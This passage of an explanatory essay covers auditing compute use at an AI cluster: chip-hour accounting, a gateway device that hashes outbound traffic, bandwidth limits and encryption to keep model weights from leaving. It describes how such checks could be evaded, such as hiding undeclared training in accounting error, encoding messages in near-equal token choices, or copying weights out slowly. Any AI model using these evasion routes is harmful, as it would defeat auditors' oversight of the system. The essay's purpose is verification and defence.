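The allowance for faults looks generous. The same paper uses a rate of one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. At that rate, this cluster would have about seven failures a month. If each took an eight-chip server offline for a whole day, the loss would be about 1,340 chip-hours, a quarter of the allowance. Software crashes might account for the rest, but the auditor should ask for a log of faults instead of allowing a fixed percentage. If staff could document only 2,000 chip-hours of faults, the unexplained time would rise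 to 5,640 chip-hours.

The largest uncertainty is in the 361,000 chip-hours of declared jobs. If efficient software could have finished them in 5 per cent less time, they could hide 18,050 chip-hours of undeclared work, more than eight times the unexplained remainder. Honest companies also run inefficient software, so slowness alone is weak evidence of undeclared work.

In percentage terms, this account compares well with that of a plutonium plant, where the IAEA expects an error of 1 per cent. A 1 per cent error here would be almost 3,700 chip-hours. But tokens have no agreed equivalent of plutonium's 8-kilogram significant quantity. Suppose a million tokens were enough to seriously help someone with a dangerous project. One copy of the model could write them in 17 minutes, using 2.2 chip-hours, or 0.0006 per cent of the month's capacity.

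To detect 8 kilograms reliably, the example plutonium plant had to keep its error to about 0.24 per cent of what it handled. To detect a million tokens as reliably, the cluster's account would have to be more than 1,000 times as precise. The next account also can't correct a mistake the way a new plutonium count can, because nobody can measure what a chip did last month.

Compute accounting reveals large jobs much better than small ones. A hidden training run of 10²³ operations, the amount used to remove a model's refusals in an earlier example, would take about 70,000 chip-hours if each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is almost a fifth of the month's capacity, which the company would struggle to disguise. But Scher cites a finding that about half of the technical advances behind two well-known models needed only around 10²¹ operations to develop. An experiment of that size would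 take about 700 chip-hours, and three would fit in the remainder.

### What leaves the cluster

A hidden job is of little use unless someone can get the result out. Cankaya and colleagues therefore proposed, in 2026, a gateway device that would record all the traffic between a cluster and the outside world. It would work in four steps:

1. The device removes places where someone could hide a message in the form of the traffic, for example by replacing arbitrary numbers in the address labels and sending data out on a fixed schedule.
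2. It calculates hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to the auditor, while the company stores the data.
3. The auditor later picks some hashes at random, and the company has to produce the matching data in a secure facility.
4. The facility re-runs the declared job to see whether it gives the same output.

If the company can't produce the data or the output doesn't match, the traffic did not come from the declared job.

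The company and the auditor don't have to trust the same processor. Optical splitters give each side a copy of the signals so each can check the other's equipment, and both sides contribute to the random numbers. They still need to be sure that data can leave only through the gateway, since a gateway would not have detected the thief's portable drive at Trenchant.

For a data centre with 100,000 chips, the paper estimates that hard drives to store a year's data would cost at most about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. At the same rate, drives for 512 chips would cost about €115,000. The paper suggests that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. So far the design has been run in a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second, and the paper says it still needs testing in practice.

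Messages hidden in the model's own answers are the main remaining problem. If the auditor's re-runs tolerate small rounding differences, staff can encode a message by choosing between near-equal tokens. One estimate is that this could carry 0.1 bits per token. In a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that would be enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

In a small cluster, the gateway would protect the model's weights far better than its answers. At the speed assumed for Larch 4, 512 chips would write 64,000 tokens a second, in which they could hide 6,400 bits. Stealing the 800-gigabyte model that way would take more than 30 years, but the same channel could carry 69 megabytes a day, which is a lot of text. Cankaya and colleagues reply that exact re-runs could shrink the hidden channel almost to nothing, because the auditor would no longer have to tolerate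 any differences.

### Keeping the weights in few places

None of these checks covers a copy of the weights on somebody else's chips. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem even for a treaty, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster as small as eight chips, which is enough to run the invented model Larch 4.

The best defence is to stop copies of the model's weights from leaving. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. They also favour limits on bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave a group of chips. Sending answers takes very little bandwidth. At four bytes per token, the cluster's 64,000 tokens a second come to about two megabits a second. A thief would need 37 days to send the weights through a link of that size, and users could not receive any answers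 during that time.

Larch 4's tests run offline, so the bandwidth limit could be far lower. If only scores had to leave the cluster, ten kilobits a second would be plenty, and copying out the weights at that rate would take 20 years. Scher and Thiergart expected such limits to need only minor changes to existing equipment, though they thought most of the methods in their report would take years to develop. The daily inconvenience would fall mainly on engineers, who could no longer move a checkpoint to whichever machine was free.

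The company could also encrypt the weights so that only particular chips could decrypt them, an idea Baker and colleagues mention. A stolen file would then be useless without the key. With either method, the auditor has to trust the people who hold the keys and set up the network, and neither method can recall a copy made earlier.

### What the proposers say about small uses

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small violations can go undetected because of errors in a sensor-based method. They limit their proposal to large-scale computing partly because checking small uses could mean intruding on smaller computing centres and even people's own computers. They see this limit as protection against government overreach, but recognise that a powerful model might be dangerous even at a small scale.

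They do suggest that chip-signed records and network taps might work for a single model that never leaves a closely controlled set of chips. This is plausible because those methods track individual jobs. A power sensor can be used only to estimate total computing, and the error in that estimate can hide 17 minutes of misuse, whereas a complete log would include the job. However, the most thorough taps need redesigned hardware next to the chips, and any tap is of little use if the traffic is encrypted and the auditor has no key.

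Cankaya and colleagues don't expect the gateway to be sufficient by itself. They think trying to prevent all information leaks is probably futile, and they want other checks inside the cluster to make hidden work difficult. Scher also recommends combining methods, using automated checks for organisations that declare their work and whistleblowers and intelligence agencies for those that don't.

None of them would treat 2,110 unexplained chip-hours as proof of misuse. Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation to a temporary halt of the cluster. Here the auditor could start with the days that have the largest gaps, ask for the fault logs, and re-run every declared job from those days.

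She could also ask the company to make the next account easier to check. If it moved the helpful-only Larch 4 to a separate eight-chip server and turned that server on for only three days each quarter, it would have 576 chip-hours to account for. The same unexplained share would be about 3.3 chip-hours, or 1.5 million tokens. That is still more than the million in the example, but it is little enough that she could ask staff what the server was doing in each unexplained minute. For the rest of the quarter, a seal on the power switch and a meter that reads zero would be enough.
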